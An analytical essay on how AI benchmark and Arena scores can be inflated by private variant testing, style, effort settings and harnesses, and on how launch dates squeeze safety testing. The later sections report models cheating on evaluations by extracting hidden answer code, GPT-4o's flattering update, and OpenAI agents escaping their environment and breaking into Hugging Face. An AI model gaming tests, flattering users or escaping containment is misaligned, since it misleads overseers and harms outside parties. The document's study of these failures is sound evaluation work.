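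Arena defended showing leading models more often by saying it gives visitors a better experience. That is a reasonable way to run a website, but it also gives the most data to the labs that are already ahead.

About 7 percent of the prompts that Cohere received through the Arena in December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January, so a lab that trains on one month's prompts will already have seen some of those it receives the next month.

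To estimate the benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model in the same way, except that Arena data made up 0, 30 or 70 percent of the training examples. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult requests taken from the Arena, where GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested them on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

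| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate against the same opponent more than doubled, from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, which is the paper's widely quoted gain of 112 percent. That increase is worth about 200 points on the Arena's scale. The MMLU score did not improve.

Arena replied that ArenaHard differs from the live Arena because it has only 500 requests and uses a language model as the judge. Singh and colleagues note that ArenaHard rankings have a 98.6 percent correlation with Arena rankings. That correlation describes models in general and may not hold for models trained on Arena requests, which might learn to give answers that GPT-4o rates more highly than people do. The experiment is good evidence that Arena data help on Arena-like questions, but the 200-point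 figure doesn't reliably predict how much a frontier lab would gain on the live site. Frontier labs already have huge numbers of user conversations, so the extra data would probably help them less than they helped a small model trained for 1,300 steps.

Singh and colleagues also found that Arena had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although it officially listed only 47 as retired. This can distort the ratings of models still active. The Bradley-Terry method assumes that the contest stays the same. If visitors start asking more coding questions, a retired model's old results no longer show how well it would do, yet they still affect its former opponents' ratings. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others. Arena agreed to mark retired models clearly and now keeps a public list of them.

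### What the votes reward

In a public statement reported by The Decoder, Arena defended private testing, arguing that it is good if the tests help labs fit their models to what millions of people prefer. Whether this is right depends on why people prefer one answer to another.

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) addressed this question. LMSYS, the research group that then ran the Arena, suspected that visitors were voting for long and attractively formatted answers. It added style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the chance $P$ of model A beating model B depends on both their ratings and the look of the two answers:

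$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} = \frac{\ln 10}{400}(R_A - R_B) + \gamma z$$

For length, $z$ is a rescaled version of $(L_A - L_B)/(L_A + L_B)$, where $L$ is the number of tokens in each answer. Dividing by the total means 20 extra tokens matter a lot when the other answer has 20 and very little when it has 500. Headings, bold text and lists have similar terms. A single fit to the votes gives estimates of both the ratings and the style weights, $\gamma$. The ratings estimate how the models would compare if their answers looked alike.

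Length was the most important style feature, with a weight of 0.249, about eight times that of lists, which came second. When LMSYS controlled for style, GPT-4o mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Gemini-Exp-1114, Google's model that tied for first place in November 2024, fell to fourth under the same adjustment, according to The Decoder's *Google's new experimental Gemini model leads AI rankings*. Part of its high ranking therefore came from how its answers looked. Google may still have chosen this variant for reasons other than its formatting.

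Style control can also remove too much. A longer answer sometimes wins because it explains the reasoning, and the method cannot distinguish useful length from padding. LMSYS acknowledges that its analysis is observational and says that separating the two would require randomised trials. In August 2025, Arena stopped applying style control by default to its web search leaderboard after noticing that its effects there differed from those in ordinary chat.

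Arena votes help a lab choose among variants to the extent that Arena visitors want the same things as the lab's customers. Suppose private testing finds a variant that is truly 14 points better on the Arena, as in the example above. If performance on a customer's own tasks varies just as much between variants but has a correlation of only 0.3 with Arena performance, the expected gain on those tasks is about 4 points. If the correlation is negative, because visitors like long answers and the customer needs short ones, choosing the variant with the highest Arena score makes the product worse for that customer. A real gain on the leaderboard can therefore mislead buyers more than a lucky score, because the gain does not fade as votes accumulate.

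### Private variants and preliminary scores since 2025

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every score, including those of private variants, and suggested a limit of about three variants per provider at a time. With 1,200 votes per variant, luck would be expected to raise the best score by about 8 points among three variants, compared with 20 among 27. Arena accepted neither proposal and chose instead to label the scores most likely to be inflated.

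Under its *Leaderboard Policy* of May 2025, LMArena labeled a score "provisional" only if the lab had tested more than 10 variants in parallel, and removed the label once the released model had 2,000 new votes. A lab could therefore test 10 variants with 3,000 votes each, gain about 10 points from luck, and receive no label. Since September 2025, Arena has marked the score of every model that it tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

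Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (April 2026), still lets labs test any number of variants if the site has room for them. A lab can withdraw a variant early, and Arena shares the results only with that lab. A lab may also announce a score up to two weeks before it releases the model, provided it confirms in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena no longer specifies how many new votes are enough.

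New votes reduce the luck in a score at a predictable rate. If a variant has $n$ votes from private testing and then collects $m$ new ones, and Arena counts them all equally, the expected excess becomes

$$b\,\frac{n}{n+m}$$

where $b$ is the excess at the start. Take the best of 27 equally good variants, with 1,200 votes and an excess of 20 points. After 1,200 new votes the excess is 10 points, after 3,600 it is 5, and after 10,800 it is 2. If Arena discarded the private votes, the excess would disappear as soon as the new score replaced the old one.

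Arena is therefore right that the bias goes to zero, but this takes time, and the first days matter most to a lab. Journalists write about a new leader on the day it appears, usually from the preliminary score. By the time the bias has faded, a newer model may be in first place. Arena has shortened the wait by collecting votes faster. Since May 2026 it has also counted votes from ordinary chats in which it occasionally shows the user two competing answers.

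Arena sometimes revises scores after a launch. It added OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-2 to its leaderboards on 21 April 2026 and updated the score on 5 May, saying the new score reflected its full user base. In July it recalculated several scores for Claude Fable 5 using only votes from 1 July onwards. The changelog does not give the size of either change, so we can't use them to estimate how inflated early scores usually are. Arena could measure this by comparing every model's preliminary score with its score from later votes alone. If best-of-N selection still inflates early scores, scores should fall on average, and fall further for labs that tested more variants.

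Some labs put successive versions on the leaderboard openly. Amazon listed five dated versions of an experimental Nova chat model between October 2025 and March 2026. Anyone can see the weaker versions as well as the best one, and can allow for the number of attempts when judging the highest score. Amazon may still have tested other variants privately before each listing.

Outsiders seldom know how many variants a lab tested. In the most recent study, *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many hidden variants it would take to make a published lead unconvincing. Without hidden variants, a lead normally counts as evidence if it is at least 1.64 times its standard error. They calculate that if a lab chose the best of 27 variants with independent errors, it needs a lead of about 2.7 standard errors. For two Arena models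 that each have a standard error of 10 points, this raises the required lead from 23 points to 39.

The requirement is lower if the variants tend to make the same mistakes. On a fixed benchmark, all variants answer the same questions, and two that get the same ones wrong get the same score, so testing both gives the lab no extra chance of a lucky score. Yang and Chen find that 27 variants can be equivalent to anywhere from 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. Variants on the Arena are closer to independent because each one answers different requests from different visitors, which is why even identical copies of Aya Vision scored differently.

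Yang and Chen then applied their method to the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. In 391 of the 394 pairs of neighbouring models they examined from different providers, the higher-ranked model's lead was too small to count as evidence that it was better, even if nobody had tested any hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. Ordinary noise is therefore a bigger problem than private testing when comparing neighbours on a crowded leaderboard, and best-of-N selection matters mainly for the few leads that would otherwise count as evidence.

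They suggest that leaderboards ask each lab how many candidates it tested and publish how well its lead holds up. But the number alone would not be enough, because their calculation assumes that the lab settled on its candidates before seeing any scores. A lab violates this assumption if it studies the votes on its first ten variants and builds the next ten to suit them, which private testing on the Arena allows.

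## Whether the model that was scored is the model that ships

A lab can also publish an accurate score for a model that customers never get. A benchmark score depends on both the weights and how the model is run, so it applies to a product only if customers get the same weights, system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), reasoning effort, tools and number of attempts at each question as in the test.

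### How the match can fail

The scored model and the shipped model have different weights if the lab keeps training after the test or submits a variant it doesn't intend to sell. Safety tests have the same weakness when a lab runs them on an earlier checkpoint.

Even if the weights are the same, a different system prompt can make a model's answers longer or better formatted, which Arena voters tend to reward. Arena lets providers choose the system prompt for a public model on its site, and its policy does not require them to give customers the same one.

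Reasoning effort is a setting for how long a model works before it answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at its five settings on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one score. The model scored 58 at the lowest setting and 66 at the highest, which used 11 times as many output tokens.

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra, published on 3 September 2026, also listed scores for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that after publication, OpenAI raised Sol's score on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test, from 5.5 to 11.5 percent. OpenAI later said the higher score came from an effort level that customers could not buy.

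A model's score can depend more on the harness, the software that connects the model to a test and determines what it can use and remember, than on reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares two harnesses on turn-based games that come without instructions. In the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, Astra scored at most 62.7 percent. With an adapter that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, it scored up to 99.9 percent, and still scored 96.7 percent with reasoning effort set to "none". The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that a widely shared comparison, 99.9 percent for Astra against 7.8 percent for Sol, used scores from different harnesses.

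OpenAI states on its launch page that its scores are the highest achieved at any effort level. With the adapter, Astra scored 98.6 percent at maximum effort and 99.9 percent at the lower "high" setting. Forlini reports that a draft for journalists gave 98.6 percent and the published page gave 99.99, so OpenAI apparently switched to reporting the best score from the six effort levels. This is best-of-N selection across effort settings instead of model variants, although the gain here was tiny.

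A lab can also have a model answer each question many times and submit the most common answer. This can raise the score considerably, but a customer who pays for one answer doesn't get the benefit.

### Llama 4 on the Arena

Meta tested 27 variants privately on the Arena before releasing Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. It advertised the second-place score of Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, but developers who downloaded Llama 4 Maverick got a different model.

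Within days, the Arena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was customised "to optimize for human preference". It added that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". The Arena published more than 2,000 of the battles so that people could read the answers, and added the downloadable version to the site. TechCrunch reported on 11 April that this version ranked 32nd.

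A drop of 30 places is far too large to attribute to chance in the voting. Visitors preferred the experimental model's answers, so its score was accurate for that model, but nobody could download it. The word "Experimental" in its name did little to warn people of this, because labs normally use it for an early version of a model they may later sell.

Meta denied artificially boosting Llama 4's scores. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the benchmark results, according to Forlini.

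### OpenAI's o3 before and after release

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o3 on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025. The non-profit ARC Prize tested both versions on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. The results below are for the 100 puzzles that ARC Prize keeps semi-private.

| Version | Compute | Score |
|---|---|---|
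| o3-preview, December 2024 | 6 samples per puzzle, about 335,000 tokens | 75.7% |
| o3-preview, December 2024 | 1,024 samples per puzzle, about 57 million tokens | 87.5% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Low effort | 41% |
| Released o3, April 2025 | Medium effort | 53% |
| Released o3, mid-2025 | High effort, about $0.50 per puzzle | 60.8% |

ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) gives the preview's costs as about $27 per puzzle for the low-compute run and $4,560 for the high-compute run. Earlier estimates, repeated in *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), were $200 and $20,000. The preview never had a price, so ARC Prize based its estimates on the prices of other OpenAI models. Token counts are a better measure of the computing each score required. By that measure, the high-compute run used about 170 times as much computing to score 12 percentage points higher.

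The released model's best score is 15 points below the preview's cheaper result. Each score has a standard error of 4 to 5 points on 100 puzzles, so the gap is probably real. Its cause is harder to establish because several things changed at once. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and able to read images, and that customers could not get the preview's level of compute. OpenAI had also trained the preview on 75 percent of the benchmark's public training puzzles, and ARC Prize had no version trained without them for comparison.

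An incomplete run can give a misleading score. When ARC Prize first tried to test the released model at high effort, the model answered only 37 of the 100 puzzles and got 82 percent of those right. Counting the missing answers as wrong would have given about 30 percent. ARC Prize left both figures off its leaderboard because the puzzles that were answered first tended to be easier. The 60.8 percent in the table comes from a later run at high effort, listed in ARC Prize's *We tested every major AI reasoning system. There is no clear winner*.

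The proportional gap was even larger on FrontierMath, a set of very hard and mostly unpublished mathematics problems. In OpenAI's December demonstration, o3 scored slightly over 25 percent (Fortune, 2025). Epoch AI, the research institute that runs the benchmark, tested the released model in April and got about 10 percent. Gülen (2025) notes that OpenAI had also published a lower score in December that matched Epoch's, and that Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, had attributed the higher score to "aggressive test-time compute settings".

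Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, wrote that outsiders did not know what the higher scores meant, and that he was fairly sure the public could not get that performance from the model. Crouse (2025) reports in *OpenAI’s o3* that the set of problems had also changed since December, so the comparison isn't exact.

OpenAI also had unusual access to this test. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems and could see the solutions to all but 50. In June 2026, Epoch corrected or removed 42 percent of the problems, which means it had tested o3 on a partly faulty set. Models have since far exceeded both scores.

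### Names that stay fixed while the model changes

OpenAI had offered the model behind ChatGPT to developers since August 2024, under the alias chatgpt-4o-latest. In late March 2025 it switched the alias to new weights and announced the change in a short social media post listing four improvements, including fewer emojis. The new version debuted in second place on the Arena. Willison (2025) called the alias risky to build software on because the model behind it tended to change without warning. OpenAI promised to bring the improvements to a dated model in the following weeks.

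Suppose a researcher tests one wording of a request on 20 March and another on 3 April, both through the alias, and the score rises from 60 to 66 percent. The new wording or the new weights may have caused the rise. Running both wordings on the same day would isolate the effect of the wording, but only for the new model. Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat the March test unless the company also offers the old weights under a dated name.

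The Arena adds dates to entries such as gpt-5.2-chat-latest-20260210, from February 2026. Without the dates, votes for two different models could count towards one rating, which would break the Bradley-Terry method's assumption that a model's strength is constant. The date identifies the version that received the votes but does not make that version available again.

More than one model may answer the questions in a test, even when the model name is pinned. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety classifiers blocked some requests or passed them to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, the testing company Vals AI published two sets of scores to account for this. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Fable 5 scored 93 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 56 percent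 when Vals AI counted them as failures. The first score measures the combination of models that a customer with the fallback switched on would get. Both scores can change whenever Anthropic adjusts the classifiers.

### The Arena's rules in 2026

The Arena's current policy would exclude Meta's experimental Llama. The Arena ranks only models that the public can use or that are about to be released. To have a model listed before release, the lab must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical, commit publicly to releasing the model within two weeks of the score, and give the Arena access for at least 30 days. If the lab breaks any of these conditions, the Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

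The 30-day minimum also applies to the API of a model that is already public. It prevents a lab from running an expensive model just long enough to get a good score. But customers keep a model for much longer than 30 days, and the lab may replace or retire the model on day 31.

Written confirmation is only a promise, and the policy describes no technical check. The Arena requires this confirmation only for early listings. If a lab tests a model under a codename and releases it later, the policy calls for a "preliminary" label and new votes but no written statement.

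The new votes can serve as a check. Under the approximation in the previous section, the difference between two scores based on $n$ votes each has a standard error of about $491/\sqrt{n}$ points. A 30-point drop after release would be twice its standard error with about 1,100 votes on each version, but a 10-point drop would need about 9,600 votes on each to reach that threshold. The Arena could therefore quickly catch a substitution as large as Meta's, but a small change could go unnoticed for weeks.

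Arena has also made its model names more specific. Its 2026 changelog lists Claude Opus 5 separately at high and at maximum effort, and marks some coding entries as using OpenAI's Codex harness. The site lists copies of a model separately if different companies host them, because hosting can affect the results.

### How independent testers handle launch day

A tester needs early access to publish results on launch day, and only the lab can provide it. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5.1 before release with Anthropic's cooperation. It also ran all five effort settings in advance for its *Claude Opus 5* (2026). Publishing every setting with its cost helps buyers find the score that applies to them. The tester still has to trust that the lab has connected it to the model that will go on sale. Repeating part of the test on the public service would remove that doubt.

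ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* marks early results as "preview" and treats them as unofficial. For one unreleased model, ARC Prize said it would repeat the test after release. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required all users to let it keep their prompts for 30 days, which would have exposed the private puzzles. Since Astra's launch, ARC Prize has published clearly labelled results from both harnesses.

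Epoch AI gives every model the same instructions, a tool for running Python code and a limit of one million tokens per problem, according to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Using the same setup makes models easier to compare but can understate what a model could do with better tools. In early 2025, OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32 percent of FrontierMath, while Epoch got 11 percent. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used a stronger harness, more compute or a different set of problems, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*. The lower figure is more relevant to a buyer who plans to use the model with ordinary tools.

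### Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, September 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days later. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls the model the world's most intelligent. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 61 on the Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5.1's 66.

Both scores come from the same tester, with each model at its "max" setting. But each lab defines "max" for itself, so the shared label doesn't mean the models did equal amounts of work. One step down, at "xhigh", Fable 5.1 still scored 65, and its cost per task fell from $3.76 to $2.72. At its lowest setting it scored 58, below Astra's best. Artificial Analysis also found that Astra set a new frontier for score against output tokens, meaning that any model that beat its score used more tokens. Fable 5.1 therefore keeps its lead after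 a moderate cut in effort, but probably wouldn't if both models used the same number of output tokens.

Astra cost 75 percent more per task than OpenAI's own older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which also scored 61. Astra was much better value in coding, where it matched the older Fable 5's score of 67 on Artificial Analysis' Coding Agent Index at less than half the cost. Fable 5.1 scored 70 on the coding index, and it cost 20 percent more to run than Fable 5 on the main index. If it also cost at least as much as Fable 5 in coding, it was more than twice as expensive as Astra for three more points. Each model ran in its own developer's coding tool, so the tools may explain part of the gap.

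Uncertainty matters most on small tests. OpenAI's launch page gave Astra 97.6 percent on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of that benchmark, and Forlini found three successive scores there for Fable 5.1. Tier 4 has 41 private problems, and each of these percentages corresponds to a whole number of them, with Astra solving 40.

A simple test uses only the problems that one model solved and the other missed. If the models were equally good, either one would be equally likely to have solved each of these problems. Under that assumption, the chance of a gap at least this large in Astra's favour depends slightly on whether Fable 5.1 also missed the one problem that Astra missed, so the table gives a range.

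| Fable 5.1's score on OpenAI's page | Problems solved | Chance of such a gap between equal models |
|---|---|---|
| 87.8%, first version | 36 | 6–11% |
| 78%, about three hours later | 32 | 0.4–1.1% |
| 83%, the next day | 34 | 1.6–3.5% |

The evidence for Astra's lead could have looked weak or strong depending on the hour someone read it. The last version supports the lead fairly well. But OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards, so the two models may have been run with different effort levels and token limits.

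Changing which tests are included can reverse the overall order. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks on a different scale, put Astra ahead by 166 to 164. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced or revised several of the tests in its index. Astra then scored 57, and the leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 58. If Fable 5.1 was still in the ranking, its five-point lead over Astra had shrunk to at most one point.

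The differences in particular skills are better supported. Fable 5.1 also led on software engineering in Epoch's results, by 167 to 164, although that lead might disappear if the models were compared at equal cost. Astra set a record on Epoch's mathematics index, which agrees with its FrontierMath result, but the two may share some of the same problems.

The labs' next flagship models took the top two places on both indexes in November. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) placed GPT-6.2 Astra at 62, behind Claude Fable 5.2 at 65. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that Fable 5.2 cost $26.54 and took 44 minutes per task at the setting used for that score. LeMagIT's *Claude Fable 5.2 est toujours plus performant…et encore très cher* (2026) found it less efficient at medium and low effort. Hong (2026) tested both models on real tasks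 from Epoch's work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and neither met the standard Epoch sets for its employees.

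## How launch dates affect safety testing and reporting

Critics of competitive launches make four claims: a rival's plans push a lab to launch early, the early date cuts safety testing short, shorter testing misses faults, and those faults then reach users. Each claim has some evidence, but no public case documents all four. The evidence is weakest for the third claim, that a few more days of testing would have found what the lab missed.

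### The launch of GPT-4o in May 2024

GPT-4o is the closest to a complete example of a launch date affecting safety testing. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported, in an article reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date and testers then fitted the company's new tests for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people told the newspaper that safety staff had felt pressure to hurry. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began.

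A member of the testing team conceded that the timing had been "squeezed" but said that a week was enough to complete the tests. The team had spent the preceding weeks on dry runs and had booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. It had also agreed with company leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a sensible precaution because it let OpenAI keep its launch date without releasing a model that had failed, but it only helped with faults that testers could find within the week.

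OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, a day before Google's annual developer conference. The Post did not link the date to a competitor, but in September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had wanted to launch before Google. The Journal also reported that a later analysis found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card, its report on the model's risks and tests, rated persuasion as borderline "medium", and the company's rules allowed it to release models rated medium. If that rating is correct, a longer test of persuasion would not have stopped the launch.

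Some outside testing of GPT-4o finished after its public launch. Red-teamers, who try to make a model misbehave, had access to versions of it from early March until late June. METR, a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, dates its GPT-4o evaluation to 7 August in its *Evaluation reports*. OpenAI published the system card the next day, almost three months after the launch.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

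OpenAI promised to allow more time for testing in future, but in April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it was allowing less. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) says eight people told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to assess its models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reports that testers of GPT-4 had six months, and that one current tester called the change "reckless". OpenAI told the Financial Times that automated tests had made its evaluations quicker.

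The comparison with GPT-4 probably exaggerates the effect of competition. In 2022 testers were still working out what to test, whereas by 2025 they had existing tests and a previous model to compare with. OpenAI was also releasing several models a year, most of them smaller advances than GPT-4 had been. A lab with no rivals would probably have cut its testing time too, though perhaps not from months to days.

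The same report contained the most direct evidence that short tests miss dangerous abilities. An anonymous GPT-4 tester recalled that some of the model's dangerous abilities emerged only after two months of testing. This is one person's recollection, and today's tests might find the same abilities much faster. But ready-made tests can't cover abilities that nobody has thought of, and those are the most likely to take months to find.

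### How long outside evaluators have had

Labs rarely publish how long their own staff tested a model, so the best figures come from outside evaluators. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, collects these figures from system cards and evaluators' reports. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it. The entries for o3 and GPT-5.5 match OpenAI's system cards, and the entry for GPT-4.5 matches METR's own note on that model.

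| Model and launch | Evaluator | Time | Version tested, where stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | About a week | – |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Earlier checkpoint |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | 15 days (OpenAI) or three weeks (METR) | Earlier checkpoints |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | First checkpoint four weeks before launch |
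| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | AI Security Institute | A week or less | Early snapshot |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | First checkpoint 15 days before launch |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | AI Security Institute | 8 days | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | AI Security Institute | 3 working days | – |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints |

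The typical testing time is about a week. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most of the serious risks it covers. Only GPT-5's testing lasted that long, and only if the count starts on the day METR received its first checkpoint. The entries are not strictly comparable, since some count days of access and others count days of work. Labs that disclose no figure are not included, and they may have allowed more or less time.

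The table shows no steady decline in testing time. METR's time with OpenAI's models rose from six days in September 2024 to three weeks in August 2025, then fell to two weeks. The AI Security Institute's time with Claude models fell from about a week to three working days. Testing was also not consistently shorter when rival models came out close together. Opus 4.6, which had the shortest testing time, came out within half an hour of a rival's model, but GPT-5, which had the longest, came out only two days after Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

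METR had better information as well as more time to test GPT-5. OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" about how it had trained and monitored the model, which made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). METR also used AI to review the model's written reasoning and found many cases of cheating.

An evaluator with good access to a model can still fail to get a measurement. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it had the final checkpoint, a second version it calls "railfree", and the model's unedited reasoning. It wanted to estimate Sol's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. But Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

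METR's estimate was about 11 hours if it counted attempts that involved cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures reliable, but it still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research, partly based on benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

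### Testing the wrong version, or testing too late

An evaluator who receives an earlier checkpoint may test a model that has different abilities or weaker safeguards than the released one. METR tested earlier checkpoints of o3, although OpenAI says it also gave outside assessors the final candidates. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 and found that they had stronger guardrails against dangerous biology than OpenAI's previous leading model. According to OpenAI, these checkpoints differed slightly from the deployed model, on which SecureBio planned to repeat its tests. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation received what OpenAI calls a "representative launch checkpoint".

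A lab can fix this problem by freezing the model earlier or launching it later, but neither would address the complaint that evaluators were making by 2026. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the final checkpoint comes too late, because some of the worst risks arise while a lab is using the model internally. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened well before any launch, so testing just before the release could not have prevented it.

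Apollo wants evaluators to work inside labs throughout development, with the same access as employees. Sam Altman pledged this for OpenAI in September 2026. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, including Apollo and METR, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the terms fall short of employee-level access. By early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed its four-month pilot, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). If evaluators get this access, the launch date will matter much less to them, because they will have done most of their work before a lab sets the date.

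### What extra days can find

METR caught o3 cheating in roughly 1 percent of its attempts. By the formula given earlier for repeated proof attempts, 100 attempts have a 37 percent chance of missing a fault that common, and 300 attempts have a 5 percent chance. For a fault that appears once in 10,000 attempts, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 30,000 attempts. Automated tests can run that many in a day if the lab provides enough computing power, so the launch date rarely limits the search for faults like these.

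Days matter more for work that people have to do, such as designing a new test, reading what the model wrote and finding out why it behaved oddly. Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest example. Apollo received its first checkpoint of the model on 24 January 2026, twelve days before the launch, and had even less time to test it. Apollo decided it needed further experiments to reach a conclusion, expected them to take significant time, and gave no formal assessment. Anthropic released the model anyway. Limited time can therefore leave a safety question unanswered, though the experiments might not have found a problem, and nobody has publicly traced a later fault in Opus 4.6 to their absence.

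### The GPT-4o update that flattered users

The update OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented case of a fault that passed a lab's tests and reached the public. According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards used in training. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and users sometimes gave better ratings to answers that agreed with them.

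OpenAI put the update through its usual checks, and the automated test results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version. The only warning came from some of the experts who spent time talking to the model, who said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They did not identify flattery as the problem, and none of the launch tests measured it, although OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk for some time.

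OpenAI trusted favourable numbers over a vague unease. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. After two days of monitoring, OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on the Sunday to reduce the flattery, as a stopgap before the full rollback.

Afterwards, OpenAI said that behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, could block a launch even if the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the user trial had gone well. It added tests for flattery, planned an extra trial phase with volunteers before some launches, and promised to announce small updates and their known limitations.

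OpenAI mentions neither a rival nor a deadline in its post-mortem. Running the same user trial for another month would probably have made matters worse, because OpenAI would have collected more approval from people who enjoyed the flattery. The episode is therefore strong evidence that missed faults reach users quickly, but weak evidence that labs miss them because they rush. A deadline may still have contributed, since a team with more time can investigate a vague worry.

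### The experimental label and Gemini 2.5 Pro

Launch dates also affect when the public learns the results of safety tests. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro as an experimental model on 25 March 2025 and called it its most intelligent model yet. It did not publish a model card, a report on a model's abilities and risks. In early April, Google executive Tulsee Doshi told TechCrunch that this was because the release was experimental. She said Google uses such limited releases to collect feedback, and that the card would follow when the model became generally available. She added that Google had already tested the model for safety.

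Within days of the release, Google had opened the model to everyone who used its Gemini app, including free users. It published a short model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release. This was before general availability in June, and so earlier than Doshi had promised, but millions of people could use the model for three weeks before they could read anything about its risks.

Critics appealed to two earlier pledges. In July 2023, Google and other companies promised the White House that they would report on safety tests for all significant new public releases of models beyond the existing frontier. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies also promised to be open about how they assess risks and what role outsiders play. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul pledge, which Google denied. The White House pledge has no exception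 for experimental releases, so the critics were right that calling a release experimental did not excuse Google from publishing a report. But the pledge also sets no deadline, so Google could argue that a late report still met it.

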